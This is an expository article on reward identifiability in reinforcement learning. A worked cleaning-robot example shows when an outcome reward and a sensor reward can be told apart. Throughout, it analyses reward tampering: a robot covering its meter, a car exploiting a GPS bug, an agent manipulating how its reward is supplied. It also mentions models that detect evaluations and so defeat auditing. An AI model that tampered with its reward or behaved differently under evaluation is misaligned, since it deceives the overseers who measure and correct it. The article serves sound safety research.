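# Reward identifiability and the ambiguity between outcome rewards and sensor rewards

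## What does it mean to identify a reward, and when is an ambiguity harmless?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number given for each step of the agent's behaviour, and the reward function is the rule that produces this number. For most real tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function by hand, so researchers often infer one from data, such as a skilled person's behaviour or a person's judgements about which of two attempts went better. Reward identifiability is the extent to which such data can determine the reward function. Usually, several reward functions would fit equally well even with unlimited data of the same kind. The reward function is then only partially identifiable, and the set of candidates that remain is the ambiguity.

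Some ambiguities are harmless. Potential shaping, for example, adds a bonus to each step based on the states before and after it, but does not change which behaviour is best in the environment. Other ambiguities look more worrying. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving.

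That example involves two reward functions. An outcome reward depends on the state of affairs the designer cares about, such as whether the car is at its destination. A sensor reward depends on what a measuring device or an evaluator reports about that state of affairs, such as whether the receiver places the car there. While the receiver works, both functions give the same rewards at the same times. Whether the ambiguity between them is harmless depends on what "harmless" means, and defining it requires some formal setup.

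### A room, a robot and a meter

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations that can arise) and a set of actions. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and they depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, an endless sequence of states and actions.

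The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes expected return.

The running example is a cleaning robot in a single room. A meter on the wall shows whether the room is clean, but someone could cover the meter so that it reads clean regardless. The room has three states, and the reward for each step depends only on the state in which the step begins.

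| State | Room | Meter reads | Outcome reward per step | Sensor reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dirty* | dirty | dirty | 0 | 0 |
| *clean* | clean | clean | 1 | 1 |
| *covered* | dirty | clean | 0 | 1 |

The robot starts in *dirty*, and at each step it can wait, clean or cover the meter. Once the room is *clean* or *covered*, it stays that way forever. The discount is γ = 0.9, so a room that is already clean yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The robot sees the state itself, so it can tell *covered* from *clean* whatever the meter reads. The meter matters only because the sensor reward depends on its reading.

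Three environments share these states, actions and rewards and differ only in their dynamics.

| Environment | Effect of cleaning a dirty room | Effect of covering the meter in a dirty room |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | *clean* with probability 0.5, otherwise still *dirty* | none |
| E2 | *clean* with probability 0.8, otherwise still *dirty* | none |
| E3 | *clean* with probability 0.8, otherwise still *dirty* | *covered* |

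In E1 and E2 the cover might be jammed, or the meter might sit out of reach. E3 is E2 with that obstacle gone.

The room example is a simpler version of one by Everitt and colleagues, who distinguish "intended rewards" from "observed rewards" using a small grid of tiles. The agent earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area, but it sees only four tiles. One tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The room example keeps the part that bears on identifiability and is small enough to work through by hand.

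### Harmless for what?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines ambiguity formally. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data this reward would generate in unlimited quantity, such as the behaviour of an expert who pursues it or the ranking of all trajectories by return. A learning algorithm observes f(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and can at best find some R with f(R) = f(R\*). So f sorts all reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and the algorithm can learn which group contains R\* but not which member of that group is R\*.

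The use that someone wants to make of the reward is a function too. Call it g. If the plan is to compute the optimal policies in some environment, then g(R) is the set of policies that are optimal there under R. The ambiguity of the data source f is harmless for the use g exactly when, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The result is then the same as it would have been with the true reward, whichever candidate the algorithm picked. An ambiguity that passes this test is a benign invariance for that use. One can also take a single pair of rewards that the data fail to separate and ask whether g gives different results for them.

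If f gives the same output for R₁ and R₂, then anything an algorithm computes from that output is also the same for both, so further processing cannot remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues use this to rule out whole families of methods at once, because if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is everything computed from it.

Under this definition, whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on what the reward will be used for. Suppose the data are the optimal policies in E1, and the candidates are the outcome reward, which gives 1 per step in *clean*, and a second reward that gives 2. Both make cleaning the best policy, so observing more optimal behavior cannot distinguish them. A designer who only wants a robot for this room can use either. But if she must choose between keeping the room clean and keeping another machine running, which is worth 1.5 per step, she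 needs to know whether *clean* is worth 1 or 2, and she cannot learn this from the data.

Whether an ambiguity is harmless also depends on the environment where the reward is used, because a policy is optimal only relative to an environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe a simple case in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward that depends on the next state can be replaced by its average over next states without changing any policy's expected return, but only under the dynamics used to compute the average. For example, one reward might give 1 for each successful cleaning attempt, and another might give 0.5 for every attempt, successful or not. In E1, where half of all attempts succeed, an attempt earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. In E2, where 80% succeed, it earns an average of 0.8 under the first and 0.5 under the second.

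This is why Skalse and colleagues assume a fixed environment in their catalogue of which data suffice for which uses. Skalse and Abate also find that, under the standard assumptions about how a demonstrator acts, the ambiguity is unproblematic as long as the learnt reward is used in the environment it came from. They find no guarantee for transfer, the use of a reward learnt under one set of dynamics to choose behaviour under another. Many people nonetheless want learnt rewards to transfer. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat transfer as the goal of reward learning and design a method for choosing the dynamics under which to collect hard-to-obtain demonstrations.

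The test of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or no answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it is often hard to check and doesn't distinguish trivial differences between candidate rewards from ruinous ones. They replace g with a loss. For planning under new dynamics, the loss of a policy is the gap between its expected return and the best return attainable there, and they consider the largest such gap over all rewards that fit the data. This worst-case loss is more useful for deciding what to deploy, while the yes-or-no test is sharper for identifying the kind of ambiguity. The two agree when every candidate has the same optimal policies in the new environment, because any of those policies then has a loss of zero.

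### Who is inferring what

The same mathematics applies to three problems that the literature mostly treats separately. They differ in who makes the inference and how much control that party has over the data.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in its original sense, means learning a person's reward from the person's behaviour. Here f includes an assumption about how people act on their rewards. The simplest assumption is that they act optimally. A common alternative is that they follow the soft-optimal policy, which maximises return plus an entropy bonus that rewards randomness, and so takes every action with some probability. Skalse and Abate note that what the inference has to deliver depends on its purpose. If the designer only wants a robot that imitates the person, she can use a reward that misdescribes the person's motives, provided the imitation is good. Such a reward isn't enough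 if she wants to know what the person is after, since someone who scrubs whenever the room is dirty may want a clean room or may want the meter to read clean before the inspector calls.

An agent that learns from rewards has to infer what its rewards depend on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that an advanced agent will meet "a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal". People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent may suppose that sending the reward was what satisfied them. Their article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, gives a simple example. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is, a camera shows the number to the agent, and the agent's reward is the number the camera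 sees. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. The agent's data f(R) are its own history of actions, observations and rewards, and unlike the designer, it can add to them at will. For instance, it can slide a sheet of paper with another number on it between the box and the camera, where the sheet corresponds to the covered meter.

An overseer may want to infer the goal of a trained agent. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use IRL to do this for language models. They trained a model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the model's outputs. Their method returns a probability distribution over rewards, whose width measures how much the outputs leave undetermined. The distribution narrowed as they fed in successive batches, but this narrowing is relative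 to the family of rewards they allowed, which were weighted sums of features from a fixed encoder. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder obstacle. Identifiability results for IRL typically assume that the observed policy does not depend on how the data are collected, and a model that can recognise an evaluation breaks that assumption.

Overseers can fail even with perfect feedback. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent trained to answer questions about things its developers cannot observe. Training could produce an honest agent, which reports what it believes, or one that reports whatever the evaluators would mark as true. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback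 in training is correct. The overseer's use g is a prediction about situations outside training, so for her the environment of use nearly always differs from the environment of the data.

### What happens in E1

When the robot starts in a dirty room in E1, waiting or covering leaves the room dirty, and cleaning may succeed or fail. A clean room stays clean. Every trajectory therefore either stays in *dirty* forever or spends n steps there and then stays in *clean* forever. Under the outcome reward, the return is 0 if the room never gets clean and 10 × 0.9ⁿ otherwise, which is 9 if the robot cleans the room on the first step and 7.29 if it does so on the third. The sensor reward gives the same returns because it differs from the outcome reward only in *covered*, which no trajectory reaches.

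Since every trajectory has the same return under both rewards, every policy has the same expected return under both. Let V be the expected return of cleaning whenever the room is dirty. The first step gives no reward, and the room is then equally likely to be clean, with a return of 10 from there, or still dirty, with an expected return of V. So V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V), or V ≈ 8.18. This policy is optimal for both rewards. A person who wants a clean room and a person who wants a clean reading will rank the trajectories of E1 alike, assign the same rewards along them and, if they plan in the same way, act alike.

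The agreement covers only what can happen from the starting state. Skalse and colleagues call a transition possible if the dynamics allow it from the state where it begins, and reachable if it also lies on some trajectory from a starting state. In E1 a step from *covered* to *covered* is possible, because a covered meter would stay covered, but it is unreachable. In their terms the two rewards differ by a mask of unreachable transitions, an arbitrary change to the reward on steps that never occur. Recordings of E1 will never show a covered meter, but a designer could still expose the difference by describing one to the person and asking how good that would be.

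Skalse and Abate assume for convenience that every state is reachable, and remark that any unreachable state can be removed. Removing *covered* from E1 eliminates this difference, because the outcome reward and the sensor reward are the same function on the two remaining states. This is appropriate for someone who will only ever use the reward in E1, where f gives the same data for both rewards and g gives the same optimal policies, so the ambiguity between them is harmless. If g instead computes an optimal policy in E3, *covered* has to be put back, because the robot can reach it there.

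## What can behaviour in one environment reveal about a reward?

Other rewards besides the outcome reward and the sensor reward lead to the same behaviour in E1. Suppose we see a person clean the room whenever it is dirty. They may get a reward of 1 for each step in a clean room. They may instead get a reward of 1 for each attempt to clean a dirty room, because they enjoy scrubbing and don't care whether it works. A constant reward would also fit, since it gives every policy the same return and so makes cleaning as good as anything else.

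Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control. If a controller always picks an optimal action, its choices show only that nothing else would have been better. Russell observed in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, meaning it has no unique solution. Economists had studied similar questions in the 1970s, and Robert Lucas gave a reason to want the actual reward. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern that fits past behaviour may fail after a change of policy.

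In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. To choose one, they looked for the reward in this set that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. The data don't support this choice, because every reward in the set fits them equally well.

We can eliminate the constant reward by further assuming that the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes. An action they never take must then be worse than the ones they do take. Someone with a constant reward would sometimes leave the room dirty. Skalse and colleagues make this assumption in their results on optimal behaviour. The assumption doesn't eliminate the reward for scrubbing, because cleaning is the only optimal action in a dirty room under that reward too.

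### Potential shaping

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, for instance by rewarding progress towards a goal. A badly chosen bonus can change which behaviour is best. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, never does. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

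For example, let Φ be 10 in *clean* and 0 in the other two states, and start from the outcome reward. The step from *dirty* to *clean* gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. Every later step in *clean* gains 9 − 10 = −1, which cancels the outcome reward of 1. The new reward is therefore 9 on the step when the room becomes clean and 0 afterwards. If the room spends n steps in *dirty* first, the return is 9 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × 0.9ⁿ, the same as under the outcome reward.

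The general proof is short. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with a term in the third, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, so the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

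An agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds for any dynamics. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

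Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If adding a term F(s, a, s′) keeps the optimal policies the same for every original reward and under all dynamics, then F must be potential shaping. Their proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakens this assumption to a condition it calls "distinguishing actions". The designer may know that some transitions are impossible, but whenever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions must be able to lead to them. The paper also assumes endless trajectories, bounded rewards and a discount below 1.

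The converse is easiest to see when the original reward is zero. Every policy is then optimal and must remain so after the designer adds F, so all policies must earn the same return under F in every environment the designer cannot rule out. If some of these environments let the agent choose its next state, all trajectories from a state s must have the same return under F. Call this return −Φ(s). A trajectory that starts by moving from s to s′ has return F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). Setting this equal to −Φ(s) gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping formula.

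The room meets the condition of Jenner and colleagues. A dirty room can stay dirty if the robot waits, become clean if the robot cleans, or become covered if the robot covers the meter. So even if the designer knows that these are the only possible changes and is unsure only of their probabilities, there is no other safe term to add.

The converse is about a single term that must leave behaviour unchanged for every reward and many possible dynamics. If the environment is known and fixed, many more changes to the reward leave behaviour the same.

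### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues work out exactly which rewards fit when the demonstrator follows a soft-optimal policy. The number λ sets how much weight such a person gives to the entropy bonus. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and let V(s) be the highest expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses from s onward. The value of taking action a first is then

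Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V(s′)),

and the person takes that action with probability

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

With the outcome reward and λ = 1, when the room is dirty in E1, this person cleans on about 67% of steps. They wait and try to cover the meter on about 17% of steps each, since neither action has any effect there. Once the room is clean, they take all three actions equally often.

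The person cleans about four times as often as they wait, so cleaning must be worth log 4 ≈ 1.39 more than waiting. Someone who got 1 per attempt at scrubbing would clean on only about 42% of steps. The frequencies in soft-optimal behaviour therefore distinguish these two people, which optimal behaviour can't do.

The frequencies still show only the total advantage of an action, now and later combined. Taking logarithms of the formula for π and rearranging gives

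r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V(s′)).

The observer knows π but not V, and Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that V can be any function of states. If π takes every action with positive probability, substituting any function v of states for V in this formula gives the only reward r that has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function.

The proof must show that v is the value function of this new reward. Let V be the actual value function, and consider the gap V(s) − v(s) in each state. Cao and colleagues derive an equation that makes each gap a kind of average of γ times the gaps in possible next states. The smallest gap is therefore at least γ times itself, so it can't be negative, and the largest is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. Every gap is therefore zero, so v equals V.

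Here are three of the rewards that produce the same soft-optimal policy in E1.

| Reward | Cleaning a dirty room | Waiting or covering in a dirty room | Any action in *clean* | Any action in *covered* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scrubbing reward | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-sighted reward | −0.41 | −1.79 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

A person with the scrubbing reward gets 4.5 for every attempt at cleaning, whether or not it works, and nothing for a clean room. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the short-sighted reward. Someone with this reward has nothing to gain from the future and dislikes cleaning less than the alternatives. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption about the people they observe.

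Counting unknowns gives the same result. With m states and k actions, r consists of mk numbers. The policy has k probabilities in each state, but they sum to 1, so only k − 1 are independent. Observing the policy supplies m(k − 1) numbers and leaves m undetermined, one per state. The room has 9 unknown rewards and 6 independent probabilities, which leaves 3 free numbers.

Changing these free numbers, v, has the same effect on r as adding a potential-shaping term, averaged over the possible next states, with Φ equal to minus the change in v.

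### Successor redistribution and masks

Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action. They point out that this loses no generality in a fixed environment, where one can average the reward over next states. Skalse and Abate keep the dependence on the next state because averaging hides a further ambiguity.

This further ambiguity is successor redistribution, which changes how the reward depends on the next state while keeping the expected reward of each state and action fixed. In E1, for example, the reward could be 1 for a successful cleaning attempt and 0 for a failed one, or the reverse. The expected reward of an attempt is 0.5 either way, so someone who wants to succeed would act the same as someone who wants to fail.

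Shaping and successor redistribution can together turn the outcome reward into the scrubbing reward. Shaping first moves the whole benefit of a clean room to the moment of success, where it is worth 9. Since half of all attempts succeed, successor redistribution can then replace the reward of 9 for each success with 4.5 for every attempt.

A reward that depends on the next state also has more unknowns. In the room it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries, but the soft-optimal policy still supplies only 6 independent numbers. Of the remaining 21 degrees of freedom, 3 come from shaping and 18 from successor redistribution.

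The outcome reward and the sensor reward differ in E1 by a mask, an arbitrary change to the reward on certain transitions. A mask of impossible transitions could give a reward of a million when a clean room becomes dirty again, which never happens in E1. Such a mask is a special case of successor redistribution, because an event with probability zero doesn't affect the average reward. A mask of unreachable transitions, like the one between the outcome and sensor rewards, can also change the reward on transitions that are possible but start from states that can't be reached.

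### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues use these changes to catalogue the ambiguity that many kinds of data leave about the reward in a fixed environment. They assume that the data arise exactly as the learner expects. A trajectory fragment is a finite stretch of behaviour that may begin in any state.

| Data | How the rewards that fit can differ |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy in every state | Any change that keeps the same set of optimal actions in each state |
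| Trajectories of an optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same set of optimal actions in each visited state |
| Soft-optimal policy in every state | Potential shaping and successor redistribution |
| Trajectories of a soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping, successor redistribution and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
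| Noisy comparisons of fragments | A mask of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least the changes allowed by noisy comparisons, plus multiplication by a positive constant; the full set is unknown |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | A mask of impossible transitions, plus a rescaling whose freedom depends on the environment |

The first row has an exact description too. Any choice of a number Ψ(s) for each state can serve as the new value function. The rewards must then make the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ(s′) equal to Ψ(s) for every optimal action, and less than Ψ(s) by any amount for every other action. A soft-optimal policy would fix the size of each shortfall, because it shows how often the person takes the inferior action.

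Trajectories contain less information than the policy itself, because they include only the states the person visits, and an optimal person may avoid some reachable states. In E3, someone with the outcome reward never covers the meter. Recordings of this person put only an upper limit on the reward in *covered*, above which covering the meter would have been worthwhile. A soft-optimal person takes every action some of the time, so their recordings eventually include every reachable state.

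Comparisons between runs can distinguish rewards that behaviour cannot. Suppose the first cleaning attempt succeeds in one run of E1, and only the third succeeds in another. Under the outcome reward their returns are 9 and 7.29, so the first run is better. Under the scrubbing reward they are 4.5 and about 12.2, so the second run is better because it contains more scrubbing. Two people with these rewards would prefer different runs but act alike, since neither can choose whether an attempt succeeds.

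It may seem odd that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones. The noisy judge in this model prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β sets how reliable the judge is. If β = 1, the judge picks the better trajectory 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. By asking the same question many times, the learner can work out how large the difference is. A judge who never errs gives the same answer every time, and the learner finds out only which trajectory is better.

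If the noisy judge can compare fragments, the learner can recover the reward of any possible step by having the judge compare that step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. This includes the step from *covered* to *covered* in E1, so in principle such comparisons would separate the outcome reward from the sensor reward. But Skalse and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Many other kinds of human error would not reveal how much two fragments differ in return.

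### Why most of this ambiguity is harmless in the same environment

The soft-optimal policy leaves 21 of the room's 27 rewards undetermined, but a designer can still use the result to rank policies in E1, because none of this freedom affects the ranking. Shaping moves every policy's expected return by the same amount. Successor redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged because it never changes the expected reward of any action. If the data are recordings, the freedom also includes a mask of unreachable transitions, which no policy that starts in a dirty room encounters.

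This is why Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity unproblematic in the original environment. Any reward that fits a soft-optimal policy ranks all policies there in the same order as the true reward. Their result also covers Boltzmann-rational behaviour, another common model of imperfect choice, in which people favour higher-value actions but don't plan for their own future randomness. In both cases, the discount and the dynamics must stay the same.

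The result also assumes that the learner has the right model of the person. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner must rank all policies correctly, the only error it can make in modelling a soft-optimal person is to assume the wrong λ. That error makes the inferred reward too large or too small by a constant factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee, because any reward that fits it has the correct optimal policies but may rank the other policies wrongly. For example, subtracting 1 whenever the robot tries to cover the meter in a dirty room does not change the optimal policy in E1, but it makes always trying to cover the meter worse than always waiting, whereas the outcome reward ranks the two equally. Skalse and Abate show that such disagreements can arise in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions.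 These disagreements matter because, as Skalse and colleagues note, learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy in practice. The designer then needs a reward that also ranks suboptimal policies correctly.

Even the weaker guarantee requires the person to take every optimal action some of the time. If they might always pick the same one, the observer can't tell whether the others are worse or just as good, and the constant reward again fits the behaviour. Wrongly assuming that the person takes every optimal action does little harm, though. Skalse and colleagues point out that the inferred reward might then treat some good actions as bad, but it will never treat a bad action as optimal.

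Noiseless comparisons are the main exception. Suppose a gentle cleaning method always gets a room half clean, while a harsh one is equally likely to get it fully clean or ruin the floor. Each result gives a single reward, and nothing happens afterwards. A perfectly reliable judge ranks fully clean above half clean and half clean above ruined. The better method depends on whether half clean is worth more than the average of the other two, which this ranking doesn't show. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons of fragments are not enough to compute an optimal policy in some environments. The designer could get the missing information by asking the judge to compare gambles, because preferences between gambles determine the relative sizes of the differences in return.

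### Environments and assumptions that narrow the reward further

A designer can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about the reward. Skalse and colleagues observe that successor redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward depends only on the state, much of the shaping usually disappears too. In E1, a bonus that doesn't depend on the action must have the same potential in *dirty* and *clean*, because waiting keeps the room dirty while cleaning may not. The soft-optimal policy then determines how much better *clean* is than *dirty*. But the state-only assumption may be false, and it rules out a person who enjoys scrubbing even before the observer has seen any behaviour.

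*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) examines which environments allow an observer to identify the reward from soft-optimal behaviour over a fixed number of steps. It calls an environment weakly identifiable if the behaviour determines the return of every trajectory from a given starting state, up to a constant, and strongly identifiable if the behaviour determines the reward of every state and action, up to a constant.

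They prove that an environment is weakly identifiable if it has a single starting state and involves no chance. A person who controls exactly what happens will produce each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return, so the frequencies reveal the differences in return. When chance is involved, the frequencies may not reveal these differences. In their counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random next state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The person cannot make that state more likely, so they choose actions at random, just as they would if the reward were constant.

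To get from returns to individual rewards, Kim and colleagues build a matrix with one row for each possible trajectory and one column for each state-action pair. Each entry counts how often the pair occurs in the trajectory. Without discounting, the returns equal this matrix times the list of rewards, so an observer who knows the returns can solve for the rewards if the matrix has full rank, which requires sufficiently varied trajectories. They call an environment "coverable" if, from some starting state and action, every state-action pair can be reached in the same number of steps.

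The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) from the shaping proof shrinks to zero in an endless trajectory, but it remains when the number of steps is fixed. Shaping can therefore change the relative returns of trajectories that end in different states, and these differences can show up in behaviour.

E1 has neither property. Its cleaning attempts succeed or fail by chance, and no trajectory from a dirty room contains *covered*. The three columns for *covered* are all zeros, so the returns do not constrain the rewards there.

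## Is the difference between an outcome reward and a sensor reward a form of shaping?

E3 shows that the sensor reward is not the outcome reward plus a potential shaping term. Potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, whatever the dynamics, so if the two rewards differed only by shaping, a designer could use either one in any environment, including one where the robot can cover the meter. E1 alone doesn't rule this out, because both rewards give every trajectory there the same return.

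### A test for shaping

A reward term is a shaping term exactly when it adds the same amount to the return of all infinite trajectories that start in the same state. Jenner and colleagues prove this and call such a term "conservative", by analogy with force fields like gravity, where the energy needed to move between two places does not depend on the route.

We can test this by subtracting one reward from the other and summing the difference along several trajectories from the same starting state. If any two sums differ, the difference between the rewards is not purely shaping.

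In the room, the sensor reward minus the outcome reward is 1 for each step that begins in *covered* and 0 for every other step. Suppose the robot starts in a dirty room in E3. If it never covers the meter, the discounted total of this difference is 0. If it covers the meter at once, the difference is 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, so the discounted total is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The total depends on what the robot does, so the difference between the two rewards is not shaping.

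Trying to construct a potential leads to a contradiction. When the robot waits in a dirty room, the difference is 0, so 0.9Φ(*dirty*) − Φ(*dirty*) must be 0, which makes Φ(*dirty*) = 0. Each step in *covered* has a difference of 1, which makes Φ(*covered*) = −10. The step from *dirty* to *covered* would then need a difference of 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, but the actual difference is 0. The sensor reward would therefore be harmless if it subtracted 9 when the robot covered the meter, because this penalty would cancel the discounted total of 9 that the robot gains afterward. The actual sensor reward has no such penalty, so the robot gains 9 by covering the meter.

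Jenner and colleagues also give a shorter test, which compares two-step routes with the same start and end. The robot can cover the meter now and leave it covered, or wait one step and then cover it. The difference between the rewards adds up to 0.9 if it covers the meter now and 0 if it waits. A shaping term would add the same amount on both routes.

In E1 the robot never reaches *covered*, so the difference adds up to 0 on every trajectory from a dirty room. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of the test that allows for such unreachable states: the returns of two rewards differ by a constant on all trajectories from the starting states exactly when the rewards differ by shaping, with the same potential in every starting state, and a mask of unreachable transitions. The mask accounts for the whole difference in E1, but a mask can't account for it in E3, because there the robot can reach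 *covered*. Successor redistribution can't account for it either, because waiting, covering the meter and leaving it covered each have only one possible result in E3.

### The best policy in E1 and E3

The next table gives the expected return of three simple policies, starting from a dirty room.

| Policy | E1, outcome reward | E1, sensor reward | E3, outcome reward | E3, sensor reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
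| Clean until the room is clean | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.78 | 8.78 |
| Cover the meter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of cleaning in E3 follows from the E1 equation with a success rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5: V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), which gives V ≈ 8.78. Covering the meter always leads to *covered*, which is worth 10 under the sensor reward, so covering is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under that reward and nothing under the outcome reward.

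The robot could also try cleaning once and cover the meter only if the attempt fails. Under the sensor reward, this is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9) = 8.82, which is less than the 9 from covering the meter immediately. Covering it immediately is therefore the best policy for the sensor reward. It beats cleaning by only 0.22 on that reward, but its true return is 0, compared with 8.78 for cleaning.

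Covering is optimal under the sensor reward here because it is more reliable than cleaning. A covered meter earns the same sensor reward as a clean room, so the robot should pursue whichever it is more likely to achieve. If the cover stayed on only half the time, cleaning would be optimal under both rewards. Two rewards that fail the shaping test can therefore still favour the same behaviour in some environments, but a designer can't rely on the shaping theorem to guarantee that they will.

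Adding a shaping term to the outcome reward, by contrast, can never make covering optimal in E3. Suppose a designer sets Φ(*covered*) = 100 and leaves the potential at 0 elsewhere. The robot gets 90 for covering the meter, but every later step in *covered* gives 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, and these penalties have a discounted total of −90. Covering is therefore still worth 0, and cleaning is still worth 8.78. Any other potential would shift both values by −Φ(*dirty*), leaving the gap between them unchanged. This follows from the original direction of the shaping theorem, and it gives a second proof that the sensor reward is not a shaped version of the outcome reward.

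### Not every bad meter is a dangerous one

Covering is only one way for a meter to go wrong. If a designer makes no assumptions about the others, she can conclude nothing from the rewards she observes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves this by construction. If one set of errors turns a true reward between 0 and 1 into the observed reward, a different set turns the opposite true reward, equal to 1 minus the original, into the same observed reward. An agent can't tell these cases apart, and a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

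The designer therefore has to consider what kind of error her meter makes. Skalse and colleagues do not write about meters, but we can use their definitions to work out three common cases: a meter that reports late, one that makes random errors, and one that is right only in the states that training can reach.

### A meter that reports late

Suppose that the meter always shows what was true one step earlier, and that covering it has no effect, as in E2. The meter then still reads dirty during the room's first clean step. The reward for a step can't depend on earlier steps, so the model needs an extra state for this first step. We call the room *newly clean* during that step and *clean* after it.

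Each reward now arrives one step late, so every return is 0.9 times what it would have been. Cleaning is worth 0.9 × 8.78 = 7.90 and waiting is still worth 0. The late reward equals 0.9 times the outcome reward plus a shaping term with a potential of −1 in *clean* and 0 elsewhere. For instance, a step in *clean* gives 0.9 + (−0.9 + 1) = 1, and the step out of *newly clean* gives 0.9 + (−0.9 − 0) = 0, both matching the late reward.

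This decomposition follows from a general result by Skalse and colleagues. They prove that the returns from the starting states under one reward are a constant multiple of those under another exactly when the two rewards differ only by rescaling, by shaping with a potential of 0 in the starting states, and by changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions. Multiplying every return by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the delay doesn't either.

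The delay stops being harmless if the task can end before the last reward arrives. Suppose the robot works for only two steps. Cleaning on the first step gives an 80% chance of a clean room on the second, for an outcome return of 0.72. The late meter would reward this on the third step, after the task has ended. Every policy therefore has a return of 0 under the meter's reward, so waiting is as good as cleaning.

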